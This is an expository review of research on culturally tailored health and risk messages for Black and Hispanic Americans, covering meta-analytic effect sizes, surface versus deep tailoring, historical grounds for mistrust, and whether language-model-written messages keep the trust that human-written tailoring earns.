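# Culturally tailored health and risk messages for Black and Hispanic audiences, and whether AI-written versions earn the same trust

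## What cultural tailoring is and why it might build trust

Cultural tailoring means fitting a message to the cultural characteristics of its audience. Health agencies in the United States have used it for decades, especially in messages for Black and Hispanic communities. A clinic that wants more of its Black patients to get tested for bowel cancer might put a Black family on the leaflet, quote the cancer rate among Black Americans, or ask a pastor to raise the subject after a service.

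Most people in the field take it for granted that cultural tailoring helps. *Achieving cultural appropriateness in health promotion programs* (Kreuter, Lukwago and colleagues, 2003) called the idea a truism of health education. But the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had found that researchers knew surprisingly little about whether programmes that consider culture work better in diverse populations than programmes that ignore it, as *The Role of Culture in Health Communication* (Kreuter and McClure, 2004) reported.

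For most of this time, the cost of writing limited how many versions of a message an agency could produce. It could afford one leaflet for Black women over 50 and perhaps another in Spanish. Language models, the AI systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, remove that limit, so the same agency can now produce a separate version of a warning for every person on its list. Researchers have started to try this. *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* deals with health ads for Somali American adolescents, and another team tested a hurricane chatbot with Florida residents.

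A study of whether readers trust such a warning as they would trust one from people who know them could measure four separate things, and measuring one doesn't measure the others. For example, a Black retiree in Alabama might get a text message about a heat wave. The study could record whether she finds it clear and accurate, whether she thinks a nurse at her clinic or a machine wrote it, whether she says she trusts it, or whether she goes to the cooling centre.

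### Writing for a group and writing for a person

Group targeting means writing one version of a message for everyone in a group, while individual tailoring means writing a version for one person, based on what that person has said or values. Under the standard definition, which *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* quotes from earlier work by Kreuter, that information must come from "an individual assessment", usually a questionnaire. A letter that uses your first name but gives everyone the same advice hardly meets this definition.

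Researchers use the labels inconsistently. *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages*, a 2024 systematic review of US studies, reserves "tailoring" for messages designed for individuals. By that definition, only a quarter of the studies were purely tailored, though 86% used the label. Many researchers use "cultural tailoring" for both tailoring and targeting, which is convenient as long as readers check which one a given study tested.

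Computers tailored health messages to individuals well before language models existed. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* describes systems that collect a person's answers and return matching information and feedback. *Decision Support and the Effectiveness of Web-based Delivery and Information Tailoring* describes one such system for bowel cancer screening. People rated statements about screening, and the strength of each rating determined which of several prepared replies they saw. The replies ranged from reinforcing, for people whose answer already favoured screening, to motivating, for people whose answer didn't.

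When a system draws its messages from a library, people write every sentence and can check it before any patient reads it. A language model composes sentences as it responds, so unless someone reviews each one, the agency is vouching for wording that none of its staff has seen.

### Surface and deep structure

The most familiar classification of culturally tailored content comes from *Cultural sensitivity in public health* (Resnicow and colleagues, 1999), which divides it into surface structure and deep structure. Surface structure covers the people, places, language, music, food and clothing that the audience knows and prefers, all of which an outsider could observe. Deep structure covers the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that influence the health behaviour. According to the paper, surface tailoring makes people more willing to receive a message, and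 deep tailoring makes the message matter to them.

Braithwaite and Resnicow wrote in the encyclopedia entry *Ethnicity and Health* that surface structure establishes whether a programme is feasible, while deep structure determines its impact. The core values they listed for African Americans included communalism, religion, respect for verbal skill and a connection to ancestors and history. Those for Hispanics included *familismo* (the importance of family) and *simpatía* (the importance of positive social interactions). Deep structure also includes beliefs that a health department may find awkward. By their account, many African Americans believed that the US government might be covertly encouraging the spread of HIV in their communities, and some Hispanics regarded certain illnesses as a punishment from God. They advised working such beliefs into the message without necessarily accepting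 or refuting them.

Lists like these are useful but slightly alarming, because they are close to stereotypes. Braithwaite and Resnicow warned against "ethnic glossing", the habit of ignoring differences within an ethnic group, and pointed out that Afrocentric material might suit Black teenagers but put off older Black adults. They also admitted that researchers knew even less about whether deep messages work than about whether surface ones do. Their claim that deep structure determines impact was therefore a hypothesis when they made it.

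The distinction is also hard to apply. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a review of guidance for people who adapt health programmes, found the distinction "rather theoretical", with no guidance paper describing a specific method for using it. But *Testing the Dimensions of Cultural Sensitivity in Oral Health Communication* (Singelis, Garcia and Davis, 2018) separated the two in an experiment, varying the pictures and the written messages independently in oral health pamphlets for Mexican American mothers. Culturally sensitive pictures and culturally sensitive text each improved recall. Better recall does not establish greater trust, though, and the experimenters said that the causes needed further study.

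### Five strategies, and who gets to decide

Kreuter and colleagues sorted the field by strategy instead, and their five strategies became a common checklist.

- **Peripheral** strategies package the material to look right for the group, through colours, images, fonts and pictures.
- **Evidential** strategies present data on how a problem affects the group. Kreuter and McClure give the example of telling African Americans that colorectal cancer rates are higher among Black than among White people.
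- **Linguistic** strategies put the material into the group's dominant or native language.
- **Constituent-involving** strategies draw on community members' own experience by giving them a part in the programme.
- **Sociocultural** strategies discuss the health problem in the setting of the group's values, beliefs and social conditions. This is deep structure under another name.

*Community-Based Culturally Tailored Education Programs for Black Communities* (Singh, Fulton and colleagues, 2022) found examples of all five across 74 studies of programmes for Black adults with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Some programmes used the community's dialect or accent, and some included members' religious practices.

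Kreuter and colleagues then proposed a sixth approach, doing all this for individuals. In *Integrating culture into health information for African American women*, Kreuter and Haughton (2006) examined cancer information fitted to each woman's level of religiosity, collectivism, racial pride and time orientation, so that two Black women from the same neighborhood could receive quite different materials.

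Constituent involvement describes how people made the message, while the other four items in the typology describe what is in it. *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages* criticises the typology for mixing the two and proposes a framework that separates process from content.

The process side of the framework has five levels. In *outreach*, experts design a campaign and place it in a community with little input from the people there. In *consultation*, they hold focus groups or public meetings but keep the final decisions. *Involvement* means two-way communication and a limited partnership led by the experts. In a *participatory* process, the experts and the community share leadership and decisions. In a *community-driven* campaign, community leaders direct every phase and may ask outside researchers for help. The content side lists the parts of a message that a writer can change, including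 the pictures, the language, how direct the style is, the evidence, the values the message appeals to and the call to action. For example, a message might invite people to dance instead of giving the standard advice to join a gym.

The distinction between content and process matters a good deal when a language model writes the messages, because the model can change any of the content but can't by itself give the community a larger role in the process. If an agency prompts a model for "a message for older Black men" and sends out the result, that is outreach, however many references to family and faith the text contains. The framework already classifies algorithm-driven social media campaigns as outreach. But a church health committee could use a model for first drafts, cut whatever sounds inauthentic and decide what gets sent, and the process would then be community-driven.

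It is not settled how much community involvement in making the messages matters. Earlier reviews of health programmes in general found better results with more community engagement, but *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages* cautions that this may not apply to tailored messages. Each reader's survey answers may give the writer enough information without any community meetings. In that case, AI-written messages lose little by skipping the meetings. But if people trust a message because their neighbours helped make it, more data about the reader won't replace that involvement.

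### One reminder, four ways

Suppose a clinic wants to remind Ms Carter, a 58-year-old Black woman, that she is due for colorectal cancer screening. The wording below is invented for illustration.

| Version | The reminder | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "You are due for colorectal cancer screening. You can do the test at home. Call us for a free kit." | Nothing. This is the baseline. |
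| Surface-tailored | The same words, under a photograph of a Black couple on their front porch. A Hispanic patient who prefers Spanish gets a different photograph and a Spanish text. | The picture, and for some readers the language. The argument is the same. |
| Deep-tailored | "Many of us grew up hearing to stay away from hospitals, and our elders had their reasons. You can do this test in your own home. Finding this cancer early keeps our families whole. Deacon Harris did his in March. Ask him about it on Sunday." | The argument. It now starts from history, then appeals to family and to what respected people at church do. |
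| Individually tailored | "Ms Carter, you told us you don't like the idea of handling a sample, and that you work nights. The kit has a stick, so you never touch anything, and you can mail it on your way home. You also said you want to see your grandson graduate." | The choice of content, which follows her own answers. Church is gone because she said religion isn't important to her. |

Unlike the other versions, the deep-tailored one uses the words "us" and "our". Those words are true if a Black nurse from the neighbourhood wrote it, but false if a language model wrote it and nobody from the community adopted it, and a reader who finds out may feel tricked. Mentioning Deacon Harris is also a risk, since someone has to confirm that he exists, took the test and agreed to let the clinic mention it.

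The example also shows why trials in this area are hard to interpret. The deep-tailored version differs from the generic one in argument, tone, length and implied author. If more women return the kit after reading it, any of those differences could be the reason. *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages* describes the same problem in real programmes, which usually combine several strategies. That makes sense for a campaign, but it makes it very difficult to tell which strategy produced the result.

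### Why it might work, and what a machine changes

Many studies cite a general model of behaviour change, but *Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages* found none that drew on theories of culture or message design that might explain why tailored content would work. The field has only a set of plausible mechanisms, which lead to different predictions about AI-written messages.

People may notice and remember a leaflet more readily when it shows people like them. This depends on what is on the page, so it should work equally well whoever wrote the page. But a leaflet can have too much cultural material. Kreuter and McClure report a trial in which 1,227 Black women from urban health centres received a health magazine tailored to their cultural values, to their beliefs about the health behaviour, or to both. After one month, the women whose magazines had only the cultural tailoring remembered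 less than the others, though the gap had closed by six months. The researchers suspected that the cultural material had obscured the health content. A language model told to sound culturally relevant could easily make the same mistake in every message it writes.

**Comprehension.** People understand their own language best, and here too it shouldn't matter who or what wrote the message as long as the words are right. Choosing the right words takes more than translation. *Toward a New Definition of Diversity*, a chapter from the Institute of Medicine's work on health communication, cites a study in which a neurologist used "trauma" to mean an injury, but the Mexican mother of a child with seizures often took it to mean an emotional shock. Some bilingual people also prefer to read English or a mix of both languages.

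Tailoring can make a message personally relevant. Seeing that a disease affects people like them can prompt readers to think about it and plan to act. *Combining Users' Needs With Health Behavior Models* cites an online programme for quitting smoking whose effect was partly explained by how relevant people found it and how much of it they read. AI ought to be good at making messages relevant, perhaps better than people, because it can use more of what a reader has said. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* distinguishes providing relevant content from merely saying that it is tailored, as in "This information is especially designed for you." Such a statement may appeal less to readers who know that software tailored the message, but the content itself need not lose its appeal.

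Source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy people judge the sender to be, is separate from message credibility, which is how believable, accurate and complete they find the text. Kreuter and McClure review evidence that people often rate a source more favourably when they see it as similar to themselves. The similarity can be demographic, as in racial concordance, where messenger and recipient share a race or ethnicity, or it can be in attitudes and values. Some advertising research finds that racial matching works mainly on viewers who identify strongly with their group, which hints that similar attitudes and values matter more than similar appearance.

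A language model has no race, age or home neighborhood. If demographic similarity drives trust, the benefit of tailoring should disappear when the agency tells readers that AI wrote the message (source disclosure). If a similar outlook is enough, AI-written messages might keep some of it.

Tailoring may build trust by showing that the sender knows and respects the group. The Witness Project, which Kreuter and McClure also describe, had local cancer survivors speak to low-income Black women in rural Arkansas, often in churches. An evaluation concluded that the women trusted the speakers because they told faith-based stories in a church and seemed to share their listeners' values. A survivor who does this gives up an evening and puts her reputation behind the advice. Machine-written text takes so little effort to produce that it is poor evidence that anybody cared. If this is the main way tailoring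 builds trust, AI-written messages should lose the most trust where tailoring promises the most, unless people the audience knows publicly endorse them.

### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people often apply social rules to computers as they do to one another, an idea they called "computers are social actors". This challenges the assumption above that people treat a machine as a machine. If the idea holds for chatbots, one that writes like a considerate neighbour could earn some of the trust a neighbour would get, even from readers who know it is software.

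*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* reports that later researchers revised the idea, proposing that people follow scripts specific to media, and that a direct replication with desktop computers found no effect. The replicators concluded that the effect is short-lived and limited to emerging technologies. The paper still argues that it should apply to chatbots, which are new and give richer social cues. That is reasonable, but the argument will weaken as chatbots become less new.

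Direct evidence is mixed. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, people felt affiliated with language models that mimicked their psychological traits after only short exchanges. The similarity mechanism seems to have worked without a human on the other side. However, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 3,552 people play two-player economic games and found that trust, fairness and cooperation fell when language models were involved. Neither study used health messages or looked at culture, so they show that both reactions are possible but give little basis for predicting which to expect from Ms Carter.

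### What counts as trust

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what studies measure. The easiest measure to collect is a rating of how believable a message is or how trustworthy its sender seems. The next is intention, meaning whether people say they plan to get the test. Behavioural reliance is harder to fake, because researchers give people advice they could ignore and record whether they act on it. Economic games work similarly, since players have to risk money to show that they trust a partner. The last measure is the health behaviour itself, such as returning a test kit.

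An experiment by Kalichman and Coley, also described by Kreuter and McClure, shows how much intentions and behavior can differ. The researchers randomly assigned 100 Black women at a Milwaukee clinic to watch one of three videos about HIV testing. The first had a Black man as narrator, the second had a Black woman reading the same script, and in the third the Black woman also spoke about what a woman's family stood to lose if she went untested. Among women who said they intended to get tested, 63% of those who saw the third video did so within two weeks, compared with 23% of those who saw the second and none of those who saw the first. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the 100 women were split into three groups and only those who intended to get tested were counted.

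Trust ratings and behavior diverge for ordinary reasons. Giving a high rating takes little effort, and some people do it out of politeness. Getting tested takes time, transport and sometimes money, and a woman who trusts the message completely may still have no one to mind her children. People also act without trusting the message. Someone who thinks the county is lying about a hurricane may leave anyway because her sister is leaving.

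### Grounds for mistrust

Many Black and Hispanic Americans have good reasons to doubt the sender of a health message. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied several hundred Black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee, Alabama, area and withheld treatment from them, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. In the late 1960s and early 1970s doctors at a Los Angeles public hospital sterilised women of Mexican origin, some of whom had not understood what they were signing. Given this history, the belief that the government was spreading HIV looks more like a wrong guess from real evidence than like folklore.

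Some of the reasons are current. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that Black adults receive lower-quality care than other ethnic groups and may have poorer communication with the people who treat them. The National Academies chapter cites studies linking people's reports of discrimination to their blood pressure. Other Americans may not notice these problems. The National Academy of Medicine's *Focusing on race and racism is critical to advancing health justice* cites a 2023 survey in which 43% of respondents thought it was harder for Black people than for other races to get health care, while 67% thought it was harder for people with low incomes.

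This limits what wording can achieve. Griffith (2010) describes racism as a system built into schools, courts, housing and health care, and Cogburn (2019), in *Culture, Race, and Health*, argues that policy has to address racism directly as a cause of unequal health. A warmer reminder does not change the clinic itself. It is also hard to predict whether mistrust would make people more or less willing to trust a machine author. Someone who has had bad experiences with doctors might prefer advice from a machine that has never looked down on her, or she might conclude that the agency is using it to save money and avoid talking to her.

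### Race as a stand-in for culture

Most of this research uses race or ethnicity as a stand-in for culture. Kreuter and McClure called such categories "only a crude proxy" for the values and experiences a group shares. The National Academies chapter describes how much people within these categories differ. Latinos trace their origins to more than 20 countries, their families may have arrived last month or generations ago, and they may speak only Spanish or only English. An African American may come from Nigeria or Panama, or from a family that has lived in the rural South for generations. The federal government's 1977 directive on these categories states that they should not be read as scientific or anthropological.

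Race still matters in the chapter's account, because people experience racism based on how others classify them, and that experience affects their health. The chapter proposes starting from "cultural processes", the shared experiences through which people learn how to think and act, and looking for the "community of relevance" for each health problem. That community might be a region, a congregation or an occupation as easily as an ethnic group.

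Over twenty years of practice, the field has moved some way towards this view. In *Cultural Sensitivity and Cultural Tailoring*, a review co-written by Resnicow, Griffith, Efird and colleagues (2024) define culture, race and ethnicity separately. They argue that cultural tailoring is useful for some groups or individuals but may be unnecessary or inappropriate in other cases. They also criticise the research for weak internal validity, meaning that the design of many studies makes it hard to attribute the results to tailoring. Their qualified defence of tailoring seems the right reply to the critique, because it drops the assumption that Black audiences always need a culturally tailored message while allowing that some people may do better with one.

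In *Cultural Tailoring for African Americans*, Resnicow reports a trial of dietary messages tailored to ethnic identity. Among participants the researchers classified as Afrocentric, those who got the tailored messages increased their fruit and vegetable intake by 1.4 servings a day, significantly more than Afrocentric participants in the control group. Resnicow concludes that such tailoring may help some African American subgroups. A study that treats all its Black participants as one audience could easily miss this benefit.

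AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, tells medical practices to let people describe themselves rather than infer their culture from how they look. A language model needs those descriptions too. An agency that gives it only "Black woman, 58" will get only a guess about her culture, based on a crude proxy. To do better, the agency has to ask Ms Carter about her faith, her family and her fears, and she has to be willing to share the answers with an institution she may have good reason not to trust.

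## What pooled studies say about the size of the effect

The most useful meta-analysis of culturally tailored health messages is Huang and Shen's *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* (2016), which averaged the results of 58 comparisons from 36 articles, with 30,006 participants. The culturally tailored messages were slightly more persuasive than the comparison messages (a correlation of r = .12). With that many participants, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

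*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar and colleagues, 2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials of all kinds, with 58,454 participants, and found an average effect of r = .074. This isn't directly comparable with Huang and Shen's larger figure for cancer messages, because Noar and colleagues measured changes in health behaviour, while Huang and Shen measured persuasion, which in this field usually includes attitudes and intentions too. Getting a woman to say she'll have a mammogram is easier than getting her to the clinic, so the larger effect could come from the easier outcome rather than from any advantage of tailoring to culture.

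Telling a story is another common way to improve a health message. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports an average effect of r = .063 for stories, from 25 studies with 9,330 participants. By comparison, the effect of cultural tailoring is respectable for health communication.

### What a correlation of .12 looks like

A correlation this small is easier to interpret when converted to d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so an r of .12 gives a d of about 0.24. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got the tailored message scores higher than about 59% of the people who got the comparison message, compared with 50% if tailoring had no effect.

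| Kind of message | r | d | The average recipient scores higher than | People needed per group to detect the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culturally tailored cancer messages (Huang and Shen) | .120 | 0.24 | 59% of the comparison group | about 270 |
| Tailored print of all kinds (Noar and colleagues) | .074 | 0.15 | 56% | about 710 |
| Health narratives (*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*) | .063 | 0.13 | 55% | about 980 |

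By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but even a small effect can be worth having. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 women return a screening kit after a generic reminder. If tailoring raised their willingness by 0.24 standard deviations, about 390 would return it, and if it raised it by 0.15, about 350 would. The figure of 390 is probably too high, because the 0.24 is an effect on persuasion rather than behaviour. But most screening programmes would welcome even 50 more kits per 1,000 letters.

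The last column of the table assumes a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. All three averages come from studies done before ChatGPT existed, so they don't show whether AI-written messages keep the benefit of tailoring. If a machine-written version kept half the benefit, it would differ from the human-written version by about 0.12, and a trial would need roughly 1,100 people per group to detect that difference. A finding of "no significant difference" from an experiment with 100 people per group is therefore weak evidence that the two versions work equally well.

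### Does deep tailoring really beat surface tailoring?

Huang and Shen's most quoted result is that deep tailoring, which works with values, norms and religious beliefs, had a significantly stronger effect than surface tailoring, in which they included language, diet and risk statistics. This result may confirm the claim that Resnicow and colleagues made in 1999, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

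Each study compared a tailored message with some other message. But the meta-analysis can compare deep with surface tailoring only by comparing different groups of studies, which weren't randomly assigned to one type or the other. A team that builds a message around faith and family may also have a bigger budget, a longer video, closer ties to local churches or a weaker comparison leaflet, and any of these could produce a larger effect. Huang and Shen also examined cancer type, ethnicity, message format, media channel, design approach, gender and features of the study design. This helps, but nobody can adjust for differences that the original papers didn't report.

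*Cultural Tailoring and Targeting of Messages*, a 2024 review of 63 US studies, found the studies "very short on detailed descriptions" of the messages they tested. The review also criticises earlier meta-analyses, including Huang and Shen's, for failing to examine message content carefully or to separate the effect of each strategy. A better test would randomly assign people to a deep or a surface version of the same message, with the same length, sender and medium.

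The review also shows what usually goes into a "culturally tailored" message. About three-quarters of the studies changed design features such as pictures and headings, nearly half addressed cultural identity, 40% changed the language, and just over a quarter addressed cultural values. A quarter of the studies used only individual tailoring, another 31% combined it with group targeting, and the rest used only targeting. So most of what researchers know about "cultural tailoring" concerns one version written for a whole group, often with different photographs. They know much less about messages that draw on one person's values, which language models now make easy to produce.

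Nearly half of the 63 studies had African American samples, but only ten focused on Latino participants. Just one study defined culture.

Twenty-two of the studies named no theory, and the reviewers report that the others, with a few exceptions, didn't use theirs to explain why a message needed cultural tailoring. One exception is the group of studies that cite the surface and deep model. Their rationale is that addressing values works better than matching appearances, which is close to assuming the claim that needs testing.

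Trials often combine several tailoring strategies, which makes the problem worse because pooling any number of these trials doesn't separate the effect of each strategy. *A Portfolio Analysis of Culturally Tailored Trials* (Torres-Ruiz, Robinson-Ector and colleagues, 2018) looked at 33 trials with a single US funder. Thirty combined at least three of the five strategies that Kreuter and colleagues had listed, and none used only one.

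### Holding the rest of the programme constant

Nierkens, Hartman and colleagues (2013), in *Effectiveness of Cultural Adaptations of Interventions Aimed at Smoking Cessation, Diet*, accepted only studies that compared a programme with the same programme minus a particular cultural adaptation. They read 155 full papers on smoking, diet and exercise, and excluded 132 because the two groups had received different kinds of programme. Such a study might compare a twelve-week culturally adapted course with a leaflet. If the people on the course did better, culture would be only one possible reason, and probably not the most obvious one.

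Seventeen studies remained after screening, all from the United States. Eleven were with African Americans, five with Latinos and one with Chinese Americans. Cultural adaptation significantly improved the main outcome in five studies. Results in some of the other twelve favoured it, but not significantly.

Five out of seventeen is roughly what we would expect if cultural tailoring had a small real effect, and it is hard to reconcile with a large one. If the true effect is 0.24, a trial with 150 people per group will miss it nearly half the time, and smaller trials will miss it more often. Some of the control programmes already contained cultural adaptations, so those trials tested the benefit of adding one more.

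Nierkens and colleagues report that significant results were more likely when the adaptations came as a package, when they drew on family values, and when they made the programme more intensive. Drawing on family values sounds like deep tailoring, but a more intensive programme also gives participants more attention, which may help people of any culture.

### Online programmes

Websites, apps and text messages are the closest precedents for AI-written messages, and their pooled results are discouraging. Balci, Spanhel and colleagues (2022), in *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions*, reviewed 13 randomised trials with 10,747 participants. People in the culturally adapted programmes did better than control groups that received another programme or usual care, by 0.10 standard deviations in the short term and 0.20 in the long term, but neither difference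 was statistically significant.

The paper's full title suggests that adaptation may be wasted effort, but these trials are not enough to support that. The 95% confidence interval for the short-term result runs from −0.19 to 0.40, so the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect, or a larger effect than the one in the cancer studies. The trials also differed so much that the body of the paper does not pool their results, although the abstract gives the averages. Most importantly, none of the 13 trials compared an adapted programme with the unadapted original, so they tested whether adapted programmes work but not whether adapting them helps.

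The one clearly positive result has the same flaw. In three trials of exercise programmes, with 296 people in total, the adapted programmes beat the controls by 0.48 standard deviations. Two of the trials were with Latino adults, and their control groups got a website or text messages about health topics other than exercise. In the third, with Filipino Americans, the control group got a step counter and training in how to wear it. People who receive an exercise programme would be expected to exercise more than people who don't, so the Spanish-language content may or may not have contributed.

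The review also provides no evidence about Black Americans, because none of its 13 programmes was adapted for them. Four were for Hispanic or Latino participants in the United States. The rest served groups including smokers in China, schoolchildren in Brazil and Aboriginal Australians. Nine of the 13 programmes made only surface changes.

Balci and colleagues argue that adaptation takes substantial effort and that its benefits look doubtful. That was a fair argument in 2022, but a language model makes the writing nearly effortless, so a benefit of 0.10 could be well worth having. Checking what the model wrote and finding out whether the adaptation offends anyone still take work, which doesn't shrink as fast.

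### Diabetes programmes

The strongest pooled results come from diabetes education. These studies usually measure HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Participants can't improve their HbA1c result by telling researchers what they want to hear, as they can on a questionnaire.

*Improving behavioural interventions in healthcare to address the needs of disadvantaged groups* (Gkiouleka, Harasgama and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies of diabetes care for African Americans, in which culturally adapted education lowered HbA1c by 0.8 percentage points. In another meta-analysis, of 12 studies and 1,495 people from ethnic minorities, the reduction relative to standard care was 0.41 points at six months, and changes of either size matter to patients.

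These effects, though, come from whole programmes rather than from messages alone. In *Culturally tailored lifestyle interventions for the prevention and management of type 2 diabetes*, Wadi, Asantewa-Ampaduh and colleagues (2022) examined 16 US trials in which most or all participants were Black. Community members, including church health advisers, peer leaders and a dance instructor, delivered or supported eleven of the programmes. Twelve took place somewhere convenient, such as a community centre, a church or a local park. Nine adapted the content to people's diet, faith, family or gender, and six adjusted the language or reading level. One offered free transport, parking or childcare. The control groups got usual care.

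A language model could help with the content and reading level of a programme, but it can't lead in-person activities such as the dance class. Gkiouleka and colleagues report that programmes led by community health workers or peers lower HbA1c by about 0.18 to 0.5 points, a range that includes the 0.41-point reduction from the culturally tailored programmes. Most of the benefit may come from the people who run the programmes.

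The results also look less impressive trial by trial, since only six of the 15 trials that measured HbA1c found a significant improvement. Wadi and colleagues conclude that the gains appeared at six to eight months and did not persist at 12 or 24 months. Programmes that tailored more of the four elements (people, place, language and content) succeeded more often. Four of the seven that used three or more had significant results, compared with one of the four that used only one. That could mean that tailoring more elements increases the effect, or that bigger programmes work better. Wadi and colleagues also cite a 2018 meta-analysis of diabetes education in Black populations that found no effect on HbA1c, and suggest that poor matching to people's needs might explain the result.

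### Advertising, and the studies nobody published

Advertising researchers have run cleaner experiments than health researchers, since changing an advert is easier than changing a diabetes programme. In 2009 Hornikx and O'Keefe pooled studies of adverts that appealed to the audience's cultural values. According to the summary in *The effectiveness of adapting advertising appeals to cultural values* (2019), people found the adapted adverts more persuasive and liked them better, especially when the adverts appealed to individualism or collectivism. Hornikx and colleagues later updated the analysis to cover 25 years of experiments, and their paper's title states their conclusion: *Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable* (2023).

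Tailoring can help on average and still fail in some campaigns. Suppose its true effect averages 0.24 but varies between campaigns with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then about one tailored campaign in nine would do worse than the generic version. Janssen and Hornikx (2019), in *Adapting advertising appeals*, found that adapting adverts to the audience's values had no effect on liking or persuasion among Dutch participants, even when the researchers first asked them to think actively about the advert. Results for personalised advertising also vary. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, pooled 53 experiments and found that personalised adverts generally did better than generic ones, although individual results in the literature go in both directions.

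Most of the value-adaptation research compares countries, so it transfers poorly to Black and Hispanic Americans. *Ethnic Diversity in Advertising*, a newer meta-analysis summarised in European University Viadrina's *Diversity in advertising does no harm* (2025), is more relevant. It covers 106 papers from 21 countries, and more than 60% of its datasets are American. It compares adverts featuring people from ethnic minorities with adverts featuring people from the majority. This report counts the minority adverts as surface tailoring when the viewer belongs to the minority shown. The overall effect is small, and minority consumers react much more positively than majority consumers do.

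This meta-analysis also tests for publication bias, the tendency for studies with disappointing results to go unpublished. If small studies are published mainly when they find an effect, the published ones will report larger effects than large studies do. Several of the statistical tests found this pattern, but publication bias may not be the cause. Small studies may also differ from large ones in design, and sample size didn't significantly predict the effect once the analysis accounted for other differences. Another check suggested that it would take many unpublished null results to make the significant averages nonsignificant.

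Balci and colleagues couldn't run such a test in the online health review because they had only nine studies to plot. For cancer messages, r = .12 is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the bottom, because researchers who design a culturally tailored message usually hope it will work, and journal editors prefer studies in which it does.

Almost none of these results measure trust. The advertising analysis pooled 13 kinds of consumer response, including attitudes, memory and identification with the person shown, but not trust, which the researchers say needs more study. Huang and Shen's persuasion score is not a reliable measure of trust either, because a good argument can persuade someone who remains suspicious of the sender.

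### Who the average leaves out

A small average effect could mean that tailoring helps everyone a little, or that it helps some people a lot and does nothing for the rest. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services*, a 2017 systematic review, describes several studies that found a benefit in a subgroup but not overall. Adapted programmes worked better for Asian Americans who were less acculturated to US culture, African Americans who identified strongly with their race, and Latino teenagers with a strong commitment to their ethnic identity. The trial of dietary messages in which Afrocentric participants ate more fruit and vegetables fits this pattern.

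Subgroup results deserve suspicion, because a researcher whose trial has failed can usually find some group in which it succeeded. But in these results, the people who respond most are consistently the ones to whom the culture matters most, which is what one would expect if the cultural content were producing the effect.

If so, an agency should get more out of tailoring by first asking people about their identity and then giving cultural content only to those who want it. The 2017 review mentions two studies that tried something similar, tailoring treatment to each person's level of acculturation, but neither found it significantly more effective than the untailored version.

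## Trials of tailored wording and content, including those that backfired

A pooled average can't show which words made the difference, but single trials that changed the text and kept most other things the same can help. One of the best and oldest is *Cultural tailoring for mammography and fruit and vegetable intake* (Kreuter, Sugg-Skinner and colleagues, 2005), which followed 1,227 lower-income Black women from ten urban public health centres for 18 months. This is the trial in which women who got only cultural tailoring remembered less after one month. The later results cover the women's behaviour.

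### Six magazines over eighteen months

The researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of four groups. Three groups received six issues of a women's health magazine, with stories chosen to fit the individual reader. In one version, the stories were based on her behaviour and her beliefs about it, such as what she ate, what got in the way of eating better and how confident she felt about changing. In another, they were based on her religiosity, collectivism, racial pride and time orientation (whether she thinks more about the present or the future). A combined version had equal numbers of both kinds of story. The fourth group received usual care. Women aged 40 to 65 read about mammograms, and women aged 18 to 39 read about fruit and vegetables.

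The team measured each cultural construct with its own questionnaire scale. In *Using cultural variables to write tailored health messages for cancer prevention*, Bucholtz, Teaser-Polk and colleagues (2000) describe two ways of turning the answers into text. Writers could respond to a single answer or to the score on the whole scale. In an invented example, a woman agrees that she prays when she is worried about her health. A writer using single answers might open a story about mammograms with a woman praying before her appointment, whereas one using whole-scale scores would give every highly religious reader a story built around faith, whatever she had said about prayer. The team then tried out the material in focus groups, studied readers' responses to it and consulted an advisory panel.

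All three versions of the magazine, including the behaviour-only one, had surface tailoring comparable to putting a Black family on a leaflet. Nierkens and colleagues note that local Black artists supplied the cover art for every version and that members of the Black community helped develop the text and graphics. The trial therefore tested whether deep tailoring adds anything to a magazine that already has surface tailoring.

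| Group | Women 40–65 who reported a mammogram | Change in daily fruit and vegetable servings after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and culture | 76% | +0.96 |
| Behaviour only | 65% | +0.43 |
| Culture only | 64% | +0.25 |
| Usual care | 55% | +0.59 |

Kreuter and colleagues concluded that building culture into tailored programmes may make them more effective. Women who received the combined magazines did best on both outcomes, mammograms and diet. Their magazines divided the stories equally between the two approaches, so the lead is unlikely to come from having more to read. The most important comparison is with the behaviour-only magazine, because it shows what culture added. *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services* reports that the difference in mammograms between these two groups was not statistically significant, and Nierkens and colleagues report the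 same for diet.

The lead of 11 percentage points was not statistically significant, even though the trial included more than 1,200 women, because most of them were not in that comparison. Each group had around 300 women, but their average age was about 35, so probably only a third were old enough for the mammography magazine, and more than a quarter of each magazine group had dropped out by 18 months. That leaves perhaps 75 women per group. With so few, a gap of 11 points or more would occur by chance about one time in seven even if cultural tailoring added nothing. A trial would need about 270 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. An effect this big would matter a great deal to a screening programme, but the trial was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

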